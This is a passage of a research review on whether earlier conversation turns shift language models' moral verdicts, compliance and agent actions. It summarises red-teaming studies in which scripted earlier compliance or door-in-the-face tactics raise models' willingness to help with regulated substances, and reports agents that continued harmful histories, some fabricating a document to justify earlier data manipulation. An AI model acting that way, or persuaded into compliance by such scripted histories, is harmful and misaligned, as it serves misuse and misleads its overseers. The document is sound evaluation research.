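Claude treated the escalation as evidence about the guest's motives. A gradual history might therefore make a model *stricter* than an abrupt one would, because only the gradual history contains a suspicious pattern. This is a single conversation, and Tennant and colleagues say Claude may have suspected a test, but it is still a good reason to record a model's explanations along with its verdicts.

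### Unrelated material

In some of these conversations, the user also remarked on something unrelated, such as the gorgeous weather, before asking for the final advice. These remarks made no practical difference. The average change was less than 0.03 points in every model, and Tennant and colleagues had defined in advance any change within 0.2 points either way as negligible.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found much larger effects. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the researchers removed anything extreme enough to excuse a person from their usual duties. They placed these texts and images before moral questions from three existing collections. Their text experiments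 used GPT-4.1 and three small open models, each with three or four billion parameters.

In one collection, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Where one action was clearly better, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by an average of 30 percentage points. The gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most about 9 points in any model, so a neutral story alone must have lowered Llama's probability by around 20 points, which is most of the drop. In a drift test without the unrelated condition, researchers could mistake a drop like that for moral erosion.

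The results were different when models judged other people's conduct. Gemma 3 4B gave the verdict "It's wrong" 48 points more probability after unpleasant text than with no text, and 53 points more than after neutral text. Here the emotional content itself made the model harsher. Unpleasant material tended to make models choose worse actions themselves while condemning other people's actions more. An expense checker with this pattern could become stricter about employees' claims and, in the same conversation, more willing to pad a claim of its own.

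The texts still changed the verdicts on 250 longer dilemmas from Reddit, by up to 28 points on average, but not in a consistent direction.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering didn't help much either. One example of its written reasoning may show why. The model used an earlier story about an untidy roommate to guess that the user might be in a bad mood, then considered what someone in that mood would be likely to do. Shaw and colleagues had joined each story to the dilemma with the word "Later", so the model could reasonably read the two as one narrative about the same person. The story may therefore have been relevant to predicting what the person would do, even though it was irrelevant to what they ought to do.

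Several differences could explain why small talk had no effect in the DeepMind conversations. The weather remark was pleasant, unrelated to the story, and made in a separate turn after the user had described the dilemma. The models were also much larger. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects than the small models, though size did not reliably predict sensitivity within every model family. The measures also differed, and probabilities can shift by too little to change a written recommendation. The large figures therefore give reason for concern about small models and about material that blends into the case, but they are weak evidence that an unrelated conversation changes the largest models' moral verdicts.

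### Near misses

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, report a result that could be mistaken for moral erosion. They adapted an experiment in which a person can spend money to reduce the electric shocks someone else receives, and keeps whatever is left. The 11 models kept an average of £0.36 when they made a single choice and £7.28 when they made a series of choices. GPT-4o kept nothing in the single choice and £8.14 in the series.

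However, the question changed along with the format, from "What would you choose to do?" for the single choice to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?" in the repeated version. Asking for an amount encourages a model to spend only part of the money. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept exactly £10 in every run of the basic repeated version, which looks more like a fixed response to the new question than a standard that slipped over time. Two other Qwen models kept nothing in any version. The choices on the first trial, before any history, would show how much of the increase came from the wording.

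The potential harm doesn't grow from trial to trial in this task either. When Zhang and colleagues added a written description of how the victim's hand moved after each shock, the models kept about £2.46 less on average. A history that describes the consequences of earlier choices can therefore make models less selfish, which is the opposite of a slippery slope.

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term *moral drift*. It reports that ethical deviations build up over repeated adversarial scenarios, most steeply in DeepSeek-V3 and least in Llama 3 8B. The paper measures the size of the deviation at each step. As with the five-step dilemmas, we can't tell from this measure alone whether a rise comes from the influence of earlier turns or the difficulty of the current prompt.

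Studies of requests and actions come closer to comparing gradual with abrupt escalation. In pilot runs for *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, models tended to refuse extreme requests made at the start, while slow escalation was more likely to lead to a breach later. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) compares slow and sudden escalation across several models by counting unsafe actions by agents. Neither result shows whether a model *judges* the final act more leniently when the escalation is gradual.

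*Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of when models recommend deception, lists the effect of a sequence of dilemmas among the questions it leaves open. The existing studies of moral judgments and choices supply the following parts of an answer:

| Study | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Moral choices under rising pressure, with the earlier steps in view | Figures for the last step alone, an abrupt history, and acts that get steadily worse |
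| Tennant and colleagues | The same dilemma and facts with different conversations around them | A series of earlier cases |
| Shaw and colleagues | The same case with and without unrelated material before it | Earlier moral judgments, and evidence from larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single choices against repeated ones | The same question in both formats, and rising severity |

The five-step stories could be adapted to test for drift directly. The last step of each story would have to include every fact needed to judge it and end in a clearly wrong act. It could then follow either the full escalation or a version of the story that stays mild until that step. The shuffled condition would still be a problem, because the steps of a single story stop making sense out of order. Separate cases about different people, such as padded claims from six employees, make sense in any order.

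## From judging conduct to granting requests and taking actions

A larger body of research examines whether earlier turns change which requests a model grants or how it acts as an agent. Some of these experiments have better controls than the studies of moral verdicts, but they measure compliance and action rather than approval.

### Small requests first, or large ones

Social psychologists have studied two ways of getting people to agree to a request by making a different request first. *Foot-in-the-door* starts with a small request that most people will grant. In Freedman and Fraser's original experiment, *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), a caller asked women a few questions about the household products they used. Days later, 53% of the women who had answered agreed to let a team of men spend two hours listing everything in their cupboards, compared with 22% of women who received only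 this larger request.

*Door-in-the-face* starts with a request so large that people refuse it, then makes a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to commit to two years of regular volunteering with young offenders. After refusing, half of them agreed to take a group to the zoo for two hours. Only 17% agreed when the zoo trip was the only request. Unlike the penny-jar result, this effect has been replicated directly. Genschow, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes asking 410 people on a German campus the same questions and finding almost the same pattern. But the usual effect is much smaller than the original one. Jordan cites a meta-analysis with an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise agreement from 17% to about 23%.

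Foot-in-the-door, in which a small request precedes a larger one, resembles a gradual history with a single step. Door-in-the-face starts with an extreme request and follows it with a modest one. Comparing the two can help distinguish between forces that might cause drift. If a model continues its earlier pattern of answers, it should grant more after granting something and refuse more after refusing something. But if it judges each request by contrast with the last, it should find a modest request more reasonable after an extreme one.

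### After a smaller request has been granted

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested foot-in-the-door under the name "commitment", along with six other principles of persuasion: authority, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The final request was always about producing one of six regulated substances. A pilot had identified substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, so compliance could rise or fall.

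They wrote a persuasive prompt and a neutral one for each principle, and ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total. Compliance averaged 35.3% with the neutral prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The persuasive prompts raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

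These figures include partial answers that left out important details such as quantities. According to Jordan, GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people checked a random sample of 70 conversations. Human and machine grades correlated at about 0.73, which is high enough to establish that compliance rose but leaves some doubt about the exact percentages.

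Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The other six principles raised it by about 12 points on average. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because each principle's effect depended heavily on its wording. Even with neutral prompts, and with the same models and substances, compliance ranged from 19% for the prompt paired with liking to 57% for the one paired with social proof. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

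As Jordan points out, the earlier compliance in the commitment condition was also scripted. The women in the 1966 experiment, by contrast, had actually answered the caller's questions. The 36-point rise therefore measures how a record of earlier help affects the next answer, but not how often a user could get a model to give that earlier help in a live conversation.

In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the neutral version contains only the final request. The persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model complies with a request on a related subject. The extra exchange, its related subject and the model's earlier compliance could each have contributed to the rise. A comparison version with an unrelated exchange of the same length would have helped to separate their effects.

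Models can also become less compliant when the earlier conversation looks like a tactic. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect an attempt at persuasion, "compliance rates plummet", which is consistent with Claude's objection to the resort guest's mounting constraints. Persistence can still make some models behave less safely. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that the share of safe answers from three models with downloadable weights fell from at least 85% at the first turn to at most 44% by the end of long conversations with an adversarial user.

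### After a larger request has been refused

Jordan tested door-in-the-face on nine models with 60 pairs of requests. The smaller request in each pair was for an opinion on which institution of a given kind, such as airlines or advertising agencies, was the worst in a particular respect. The larger request was for a ranking of every institution of that kind, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. The model wrote its own reply to the larger request and then received the smaller one.

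In the three comparison conditions, the model received the smaller request on its own, after answering a harmless factual question on the same subject, or after receiving a larger request about something unrelated. Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on each model. The table shows how often the models granted the smaller request in three of the four conditions, and how much that rate changed after the larger request, measured against two baselines.

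| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change from asking directly | Change from the harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 | +32.3 |
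| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |

The technique led four Claude models to grant more requests than they did when asked directly, but Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted fewer. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough that they could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted about the same share of direct requests, but with the technique the share rose by 36.5 points for Opus 5 and fell by 23 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A result from one company's model is therefore a poor guide to how another company's model will respond, even when the two behave alike in a fresh conversation.

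The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. A researcher controlling for conversation length could reasonably have chosen it as the only baseline. Door-in-the-face would then have seemed to work on every model, as the last column shows, even though the models' answers after the larger request are the same in both comparisons. This would have changed the conclusion for five models. Three clear falls and one negligible fall would have become rises, and GPT-5 mini's uncertain 5-point gain would have grown to 40 points.

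The same mistake is possible in a drift test, so the test needs the no-history condition as well as the unrelated one. But with requests from public safety benchmarks, Jordan's harmless question made little difference to compliance or slightly raised it, so the 17.8 points can't serve as a general correction for earlier conversation with a model.

### Partial answers and opposite techniques

The technique's name is slightly misleading for Opus 5, because both graders judged that the model had fully refused the larger request in only 57.5% of trials. In many of the others, it had already given much of the ranking. It then granted the smaller request in at least 97% of the trials without a full refusal, compared with 42.3% of those with one. When the model had already named the worst airline in its partial ranking, asking it to name that airline was closer to foot-in-the-door.

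The difference between 97% and 42.3% exaggerates the effect of the partial answers, since Opus 5 presumably refused the harder requests more often. But a real refusal did make Opus 5 more willing to grant the smaller request. When Jordan kept only the full refusals and compared each request with itself, compliance still rose by 27 or 34 percentage points, depending on how the analysis weighted the requests.

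Three models appear in both studies. Jordan gives Meincke and colleagues' results for two of them and the size of the rise in compliance for the third, Haiku. Haiku's compliance, inferred from the overall averages, rose from about 82% to about 98%.

| Model | Meincke and colleagues: after granting a smaller request | Jordan: after the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33% → 66% | 46% → 51% |
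| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% → 86% | 14% → 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 82% → about 98% | 30% → 14% |

All three models became more compliant after a granted request, while a refused one lowered compliance in Haiku and made no clear difference in the other two. This is roughly what in-context consistency predicts. But one study used requests about regulated substances and the other used requests for opinions, and they scored compliance differently. Haiku's rise in the first study was also smaller partly because its compliance had little room to increase. The four larger Claude models in Jordan's study granted more requests after refusing, so they don't fit a simple rule of repeating the last answer.

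### What a refusal covers

Jordan explains this by suggesting that models stay consistent with the reason they gave for refusing. When models turned down the opinion questions, they mostly said they would only be guessing. A model can refuse to declare a complete ranking objectively correct and then offer a personal opinion without contradicting itself. But if it refuses to write something usable, such as code or instructions, the same reason applies to a smaller piece of it.

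When an expense assistant refuses an early request, its reason could matter more to how it handles later requests than the size of the claim. Suppose it refuses to write a claim for double the receipts because nobody spent the extra money. The same objection applies to a later request for 40% extra. But if it refused to claim a first-class fare only because it didn't know the policy on first-class travel, a later request about a standard fare would raise a new question.

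Jordan has some evidence for this explanation. All nine models granted the smaller request more often after its own larger version than after an unrelated larger request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant for seven of them. So retreating from a larger version of the same request has an effect that an earlier refusal alone does not. The technique also failed to significantly raise any model's compliance with the benchmark requests, most of which asked for something usable. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests asked once per condition, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7.

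The explanation doesn't account for the split between companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance nearly disappeared after the same opinion questions that Opus 5 received. Jordan attributes the split to a separate reaction to having refused anything, which differs between model families. An unrelated larger request raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5. Nobody has explained why the families react differently.

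The unrelated condition also changed the subject of the conversation, and Jordan notes that separating the effect of changing the subject from the effect of refusing would require an unrelated harmless question. A more direct test of the explanation would insert the same refusal into every conversation, with and without an offer that covers the smaller request. Models did comply more often after refusals that ended with such an offer, but the link disappeared once Jordan accounted for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

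### Harmful steps already on the record

A model working as an agent often reads a log of what it, or another model, has already done. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested whether harmful steps in that log lead the model to take more of them. Each of the 100 scenarios describes three harmful actions already taken and offers four choices for the next action. Two choices stop the harm or refer it to someone with authority, one continues it, and one makes it worse. In one scenario, a student has looked for leaked exam material, bought it and used it to plan what to study. The choices range from telling the instructor to sharing the answers with classmates.

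Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe action in none of the 100 scenarios. When Rodríguez Salgado added an instruction to stay consistent with past behaviour, the same four models chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The instruction had little effect when the three earlier steps were safe instead of harmful, and no model then chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time.

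The neutral condition bears most directly on gradual escalation. In the exam scenario, Rodríguez Salgado rated the three earlier steps 5, 6 and 7 on a scale of harm from −10 to 10, and the two unsafe choices 7 and 10. None of the four models took another harmful step after this short, gradual history. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But these were easy cases, with safe options plainly listed, so a model could pass all of them and still choose a harmful option in a borderline case.

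Other models did much worse under the neutral instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. This could be drift, but the experiment can't show it, because it has no neutral condition with no earlier steps or with three safe ones, which would have supplied the missing abrupt history. Gemini's rate also fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the choices, so some of its result came from their order.

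A further experiment kept the consistency instruction and varied the number of harmful steps. The harmful steps always came after the safe ones.

| Model | No harmful steps | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 100% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at most 7% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | at most 3% | at most 3% | 76% |

GPT-5.5 responded differently to one harmful step than to two. The last step was harmful in both cases, so the model can't have been responding to that step alone. One harmful step was enough to influence Gemini. In a gradual history, a short run of harmful steps could therefore influence one model fully and leave another almost unchanged.

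The exact percentages are less certain than the main result. With three harmful steps and the consistency instruction, Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe action 91% of the time in the main experiment but about 70% in this one, although the conditions seem to be the same. Rodríguez Salgado asked each model about each scenario only once per condition, switched off reasoning where possible, and wrote the scenarios and assigned the harm ratings without a second rater.

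Smaller models from the same companies changed less. With the consistency instruction, Haiku 4.5 chose an unsafe action 14% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that more capable models are better at continuing a pattern shown in their input. They may also be better at following instructions, since the large change occurred only with both an explicit instruction and a harmful record. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two abilities.

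In a scenario about a student who had manipulated survey data, 16 of the 17 models handed over the original data when the instructions were neutral. Under the consistency instruction, 13 acted unsafely, and nine of those went beyond continuing the pattern and chose to fabricate a document that would justify the earlier manipulation.

### Granting a request without approving of it

None of these experiments asked a model whether the request or action was acceptable. The four leading models in *History Anchors* may have chosen the harmful action because reading the record made them judge it less wrong, or because they followed an instruction while still judging the action just as wrong. The second explanation is more likely because unsafe choices jumped suddenly after one instruction was added, whereas a gradual loss of moral standards should have produced at least some unsafe choices from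 the harmful record alone.

Moral judgment doesn't explain even the original refusals of Jordan's opinion questions. Two AI coders read examples of those refusals and, for 53 of the 60 requests, both concluded that the model had refused because it lacked the knowledge to answer. They didn't agree on a moral reason for any of the 60. When Opus 5 named an airline after refusing to rank them all, it had become more willing to guess, and nothing in the data suggests that it had become more tolerant of wrongdoing.

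Refusals also depend on the form the answer would take. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models sometimes refused and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. This may be a sensible moral distinction, since explaining how a type of fraud works is different from writing the fraudulent document. But it makes a refusal rate a poor measure of how bad a model thinks the conduct is, because a model could strongly condemn expense fraud and still explain it to an auditor.

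Some refusals come from a separate filter run by the provider rather than from the model. When Jordan screened 7,664 benchmark requests on Opus 5, the filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790. Only the model's refusals can reflect its judgment, so a study that combined the two could mistake a change in what triggers the filter for a change in the model's standards.

Jordan also cites research in which models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so compliance and judgment could plausibly diverge inside the model as well. To test this in a particular conversation, an experimenter can make two copies of the transcript without its last turn. In one copy, the employee then asks the model to write the 40% claim, and in the other, the model has to say whether writing it would be acceptable.

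Suppose a model writes the 40% claim in 10% of conversations without any history and in 40% after a series of smaller padded claims, but calls the claim acceptable in 5% either way. The earlier claims have then changed the model's compliance but not its stated judgment. If both percentages rise, its judgment may have changed too, although a model that is repeating its earlier yes answers would produce the same result.

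## Telling a shifted reference point from consistency with earlier answers

Suppose a model judges the 40% claim acceptable after approving six smaller ones. Its reference point may have shifted, so that 40% now looks close to normal, or it may only be repeating its earlier answers. Three other explanations are possible. The model may be going along with what the employee has shown they want. It may have reasonably concluded from the earlier approvals that this company tolerates padding. Or the expense policy at the top of the conversation may affect the model's answers less as the conversation gets longer.

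These explanations disagree about which changes to the history would change the verdict.

| Explanation | What matters in the history | Size of the steps | Number of turns | Recent turns | Target on a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved reference point | The cases | A small last step helps | Levels off once the benchmark catches up | Count most | Little effect |
| In-context consistency | The verdicts | No effect if the verdicts stay the same | Grows with a run of identical verdicts, then levels off | Count most | Carries over if the answer words are the same |
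| Sycophancy | What the user seems to want | No direct effect | Grows as the user's wishes become clearer | The latest sign of a wish counts most | Carries over with the same user |
| Inference about local standards | Cases and verdicts together | Little effect | Grows, but less with each turn | No special weight unless standards seem to have changed | Carries over within the same company |
| Weaker attention to instructions | Only the amount of text | No effect | Keeps growing | Repeating the policy just before the target removes the effect | Carries over |

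The first row describes a judge who gets used to whatever conduct they see, whether or not anyone approved it. In Gino and Bazerman's narrower version, past conduct becomes a benchmark because people accepted it. A rejected claim then wouldn't move the benchmark, so the earlier cases would matter only if they had been approved.

It can be reasonable to infer local standards, and simple arithmetic can show how strong the inference should be. Suppose a new expense checker thinks there is a 10% chance that the company tolerates padding, and that a tolerant company is twice as likely as a strict one to approve any given padded claim. Five such approvals double the odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, which raises the chance that the company tolerates padding to 78%. If the company has a written policy of paying only the amounts on receipts, the checker might start from 1 in 1,000 instead. The same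 five approvals would then raise the chance to about 3%.

If a model stays lenient even when given a clear policy, its leniency is hard to explain as a reasonable inference from earlier approvals. That inference also requires the approvals to come from someone who knows the company. A model learns almost nothing new from its own earlier verdicts, because it reached them from the same information.

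### Crossing the cases with the verdicts

An experimenter can separate the effect of the padded claims from the effect of the model's earlier approvals by scripting the model's earlier answers. The six earlier claims either match the receipts or rise from 0 to 33% above them, and the six earlier verdicts are either all "acceptable" or all "not acceptable". That makes four histories, each followed by the same claim for 40% more than the receipts. The claims come from different employees and are forwarded by a neutral manager, so the history gives little sign of what anyone wants.

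The approval rates in this table are invented. Each column shows the rates the four histories would produce if one explanation were true, or if the first two both were.

| Earlier claims | Earlier verdicts | Reference point | Consistency | Both of these | Local standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Approve | 12% | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| Accurate | Reject | 12% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Rising | Approve | 30% | 28% | 38% | 40% |
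| Rising | Reject | 30% | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| **Effect of the cases** | | +18 | 0 | +15 | +10 |
| **Effect of the verdicts** | | 0 | +20 | +13 | +20 |
| **Interaction** | | 0 | 0 | +2 | +28 |

Write $p$ for the approval rate, with $a$ or $r$ for accurate or rising claims and $+$ or $-$ for earlier approvals or rejections. The last three rows are then:

$$\text{cases} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{r+} + p_{r-}) - (p_{a+} + p_{a-})\right]$$

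$$\text{verdicts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{a+} + p_{r+}) - (p_{a-} + p_{r-})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{r+} - p_{r-}) - (p_{a+} - p_{a-})$$

If the judge's reference point follows whatever conduct it sees, its later judgments depend only on the cases in the history. If the judge is keeping consistent with its earlier answers, they depend only on the verdicts. An inference about local standards produces a large interaction between cases and verdicts, because padded claims suggest a tolerant company only if somebody approved them. Gino and Bazerman's narrower benchmark would also produce an interaction, so the experimenter should run all four histories with and without a clear policy. An interaction due to inference should disappear when the policy is clear, while one due to the benchmark should remain.

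Small interactions don't mean much, because even their sign can depend on the scale. In the "both" column, the interaction is +2 points in approval rates but −0.27 in log-odds.

Weaker attention to the policy would raise all four rates above the no-history condition by about the same amount, since the four histories are equally long. A negative effect of the cases would be a contrast effect, and a negative effect of the verdicts would mean that the model moves away from its earlier answers. To find out whether small steps matter, the experimenter also has to present the rising claims in random order.

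### Swapping the texts and verdicts in a batch

Xie and Alanwar ran the closest existing experiment, using single prompts rather than conversations. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade social-media comments for harm, judge short answers to science questions, and rate reviews with stars. There were 2,000 items of each kind. Each prompt contained a random batch of 25, and the model wrote its 25 verdicts one after another. Xie and Alanwar then regrouped the same items into new random batches.

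Regrouping changed 11 to 22% of the decisions on harm and on the science answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction, changed 4 to 8%. For example, a small Qwen model marked a student's answer correct when the answer appeared alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. Star ratings were much easier for the models, and regrouping changed only 3 to 4% of the decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed 6 to 15% of the decisions on harm and the science answers.

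The models agreed with human labels about as well in batches as on single items, so an accuracy check would have missed most of this.

To find out what caused the effect, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item and edited its context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7 to 23% of the target decisions. Replacing the other items' texts with those from another batch, while keeping the verdicts, changed 9 to 26%. So the texts and the verdicts both influenced the target decision, to a similar degree.

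The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. Lowering them by one level changed 8 to 54% of decisions, depending on the model and task, whereas replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged each item on its own changed only 2 to 12%. All these percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a run of lenient verdicts makes the next one more lenient.

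Swapping the texts and verdicts together changed 9 to 22% of decisions, less than the sum of their separate effects. Part of the reason is that swapping only one pairs texts from one batch with verdicts from another, and this mismatch made the models less certain. In about 9% of the tests, the models gave a clearly different probability in both mismatched versions than in both matched versions, and it was nearly always closer to 50%.

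The crossed expense design has the same problem. Rejecting accurate claims and approving padded ones are both mismatches, so if a mismatch pushes a low approval rate up towards 50%, it will do so in both of those histories. An equal rise in both wouldn't change the separate effects of the cases and the verdicts, but it would change their interaction, and that change could be mistaken for an inference about local standards. Using earlier claims that a sensible checker could either approve or reject would reduce the problem, though the steps between those claims would have to be smaller.

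### Why small shifts change many verdicts

A large share of changed decisions doesn't require a large change in how the model assesses the items. As in signal-detection theory, Xie and Alanwar treat each verdict as a hidden score that passes or misses a threshold. Let $D$ be the share of the variation in those scores that comes from the batch rather than from the item itself. When $D$ is small, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is about

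$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\,e^{-h^2/2}$$

where $h$ is the distance from the average score to the threshold, in standard deviations.

When the threshold is at the median, half the items pass and $h$ is 0. A batch effect that makes up 1% of the variation then changes 4.5% of the decisions, and one that makes up 10% changes about 14%, only about three times as many. The square root appears because a verdict changes only if the item's score is close enough to the threshold for the shift to move it across. The number of such items grows with the typical size of the shift, which is the square root of its variance.

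If a model approves only 10% of a set of cases, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations from the average, and the same 1% changes about 2% of decisions. A gradual history that changed one verdict in 20 could therefore have barely changed how serious the model considers the padding. This is another reason to collect severity ratings or token probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers.

Besides adding random variation, the batches made some models more lenient. Two of the five models flagged far fewer comments as harmful in batches than alone. Gemma's share fell from 49% to 31% and Granite's from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also became more lenient, by 9 to 17 points. This fits the reading of Temkit's data that any run of judgments makes models more lenient on average, although other models in Xie and Alanwar's experiment hardly changed.

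The order of the other items accounted for 42 to 69% of the variation between batches on the hidden scale, and in a follow-up experiment, the choice of those items accounted for 11 to 22%. The order of a series of claims therefore plausibly matters. But the orders were random, so the results can't show whether presenting items in order of increasing severity pushes verdicts in a consistent direction. The models had also read all 25 texts before they wrote the first verdict. Xie and Alanwar note that asking for one verdict at a time in a conversation may give different results.

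### Three variants of the crossed design

The manager forwards the six claims for information and asks the model for a verdict only on the last one. A shifted reference point should still affect that verdict, but the model has no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tried something similar with shopping. They showed models eight earlier choices between a standard product and a premium one, each with a context that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. They left out the answers so that the models couldn't copy them. The models then chose between standard and premium versions of a different product, with no such context. On average, they chose the premium version 49% of the time when all eight earlier contexts were practical and 74% when all suggested a treat.

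Earlier cases can therefore change a later choice even when the model has no earlier answers to repeat. This doesn't show that a reference point shifted, because the models may have inferred that the shopper likes expensive things. Sun and colleagues raise a similar explanation.

One test presents the six earlier verdicts as a colleague's instead of the model's own. If the model is staying consistent with its own answers, the effect should shrink. If it is working out what the company allows, the effect should be at least as large, because a colleague's approvals are better evidence of that than its own.

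Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tends to keep an earlier answer it can see, but only if the answer is presented as its own. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when it could not. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

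Models in this experiment answered the same factual question twice, so the results are better evidence about sticking to an answer than about judging a new case. Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models' changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. They found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which is a reason to doubt that models draw inferences in proportion to the evidence.

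Labeling a verdict "a colleague wrote this" may not stop a model from treating it as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a user's message. Telling a model that it had written the action didn't produce this leniency. In the expense test, the colleague's verdicts should therefore go in the manager's message rather than in the model's own turns. The leniency was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so a scripted history may underestimate the effect in a live conversation.

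The target question can come from a new domain. After the six expense claims, the model is asked whether it was acceptable for a student to copy part of an essay. A shifted reference point for padding expenses shouldn't affect that judgment, but a habit of answering "acceptable" could. If the earlier approvals make the model more lenient about the essay, a shifted reference point for expenses can't be the whole explanation. A null result is harder to interpret, because consistency may also depend on the topic staying the same.

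### How patterns of answers persist

Simhi and colleagues measured this kind of persistence for three behaviours: refusing, agreeing with a user's suggestion, and giving a false answer. They ran 100 simulated 20-turn conversations for each combination of three open models and six question sets. For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that a model would show it if its previous answer did, and the probability that the model would not show it if its previous answer did not. The two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous answer makes no difference.

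For refusals, they added up to almost 1.6. On one set of questions, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The totals for agreeing with the user were 1.33 and 1.14, and the totals for false answers were just over 1.1.

The questions themselves explain part of this, because Simhi and colleagues put similar ones next to each other, and even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar questions in a row. They tested for this with Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its responses to the same question after different previous answers. Going by their published figures, a previous refusal raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points on one set and 5 on the other. The corresponding gaps in the main analysis, which averages three models, were 57 and 59 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the test used only questions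 the model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but the influence of the history itself looks much smaller than the gaps in the main analysis.

The latest answer had the most influence, and the answers two and three back had a smaller effect. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared. That could mean that models continue a pattern only while the subject stays the same. It could also mean that much of the original persistence came from similar questions being next to each other.

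A model's internal state at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Simhi and colleagues also averaged the states in which a model refused, averaged those in which it didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. They did the same for the other behaviours. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 for false answers. Across models and question sets, behaviours with wider angles also persisted more, with a correlation of 0.78. When a model switched behaviour, its internal state turned through only about three quarters of the angle on average, as if some of the previous pattern remained.

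Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap". The angle alone can't explain the persistence, though, because it stayed about the same in the shuffled conversations, where most of the persistence was gone. The evidence is mostly a correlation between two measures of the same behaviour, and none of the behaviours is a moral verdict. If an expense checker worked the same way, its sixth approval would influence it more than its first.

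### Does the model still register the case as harmful?

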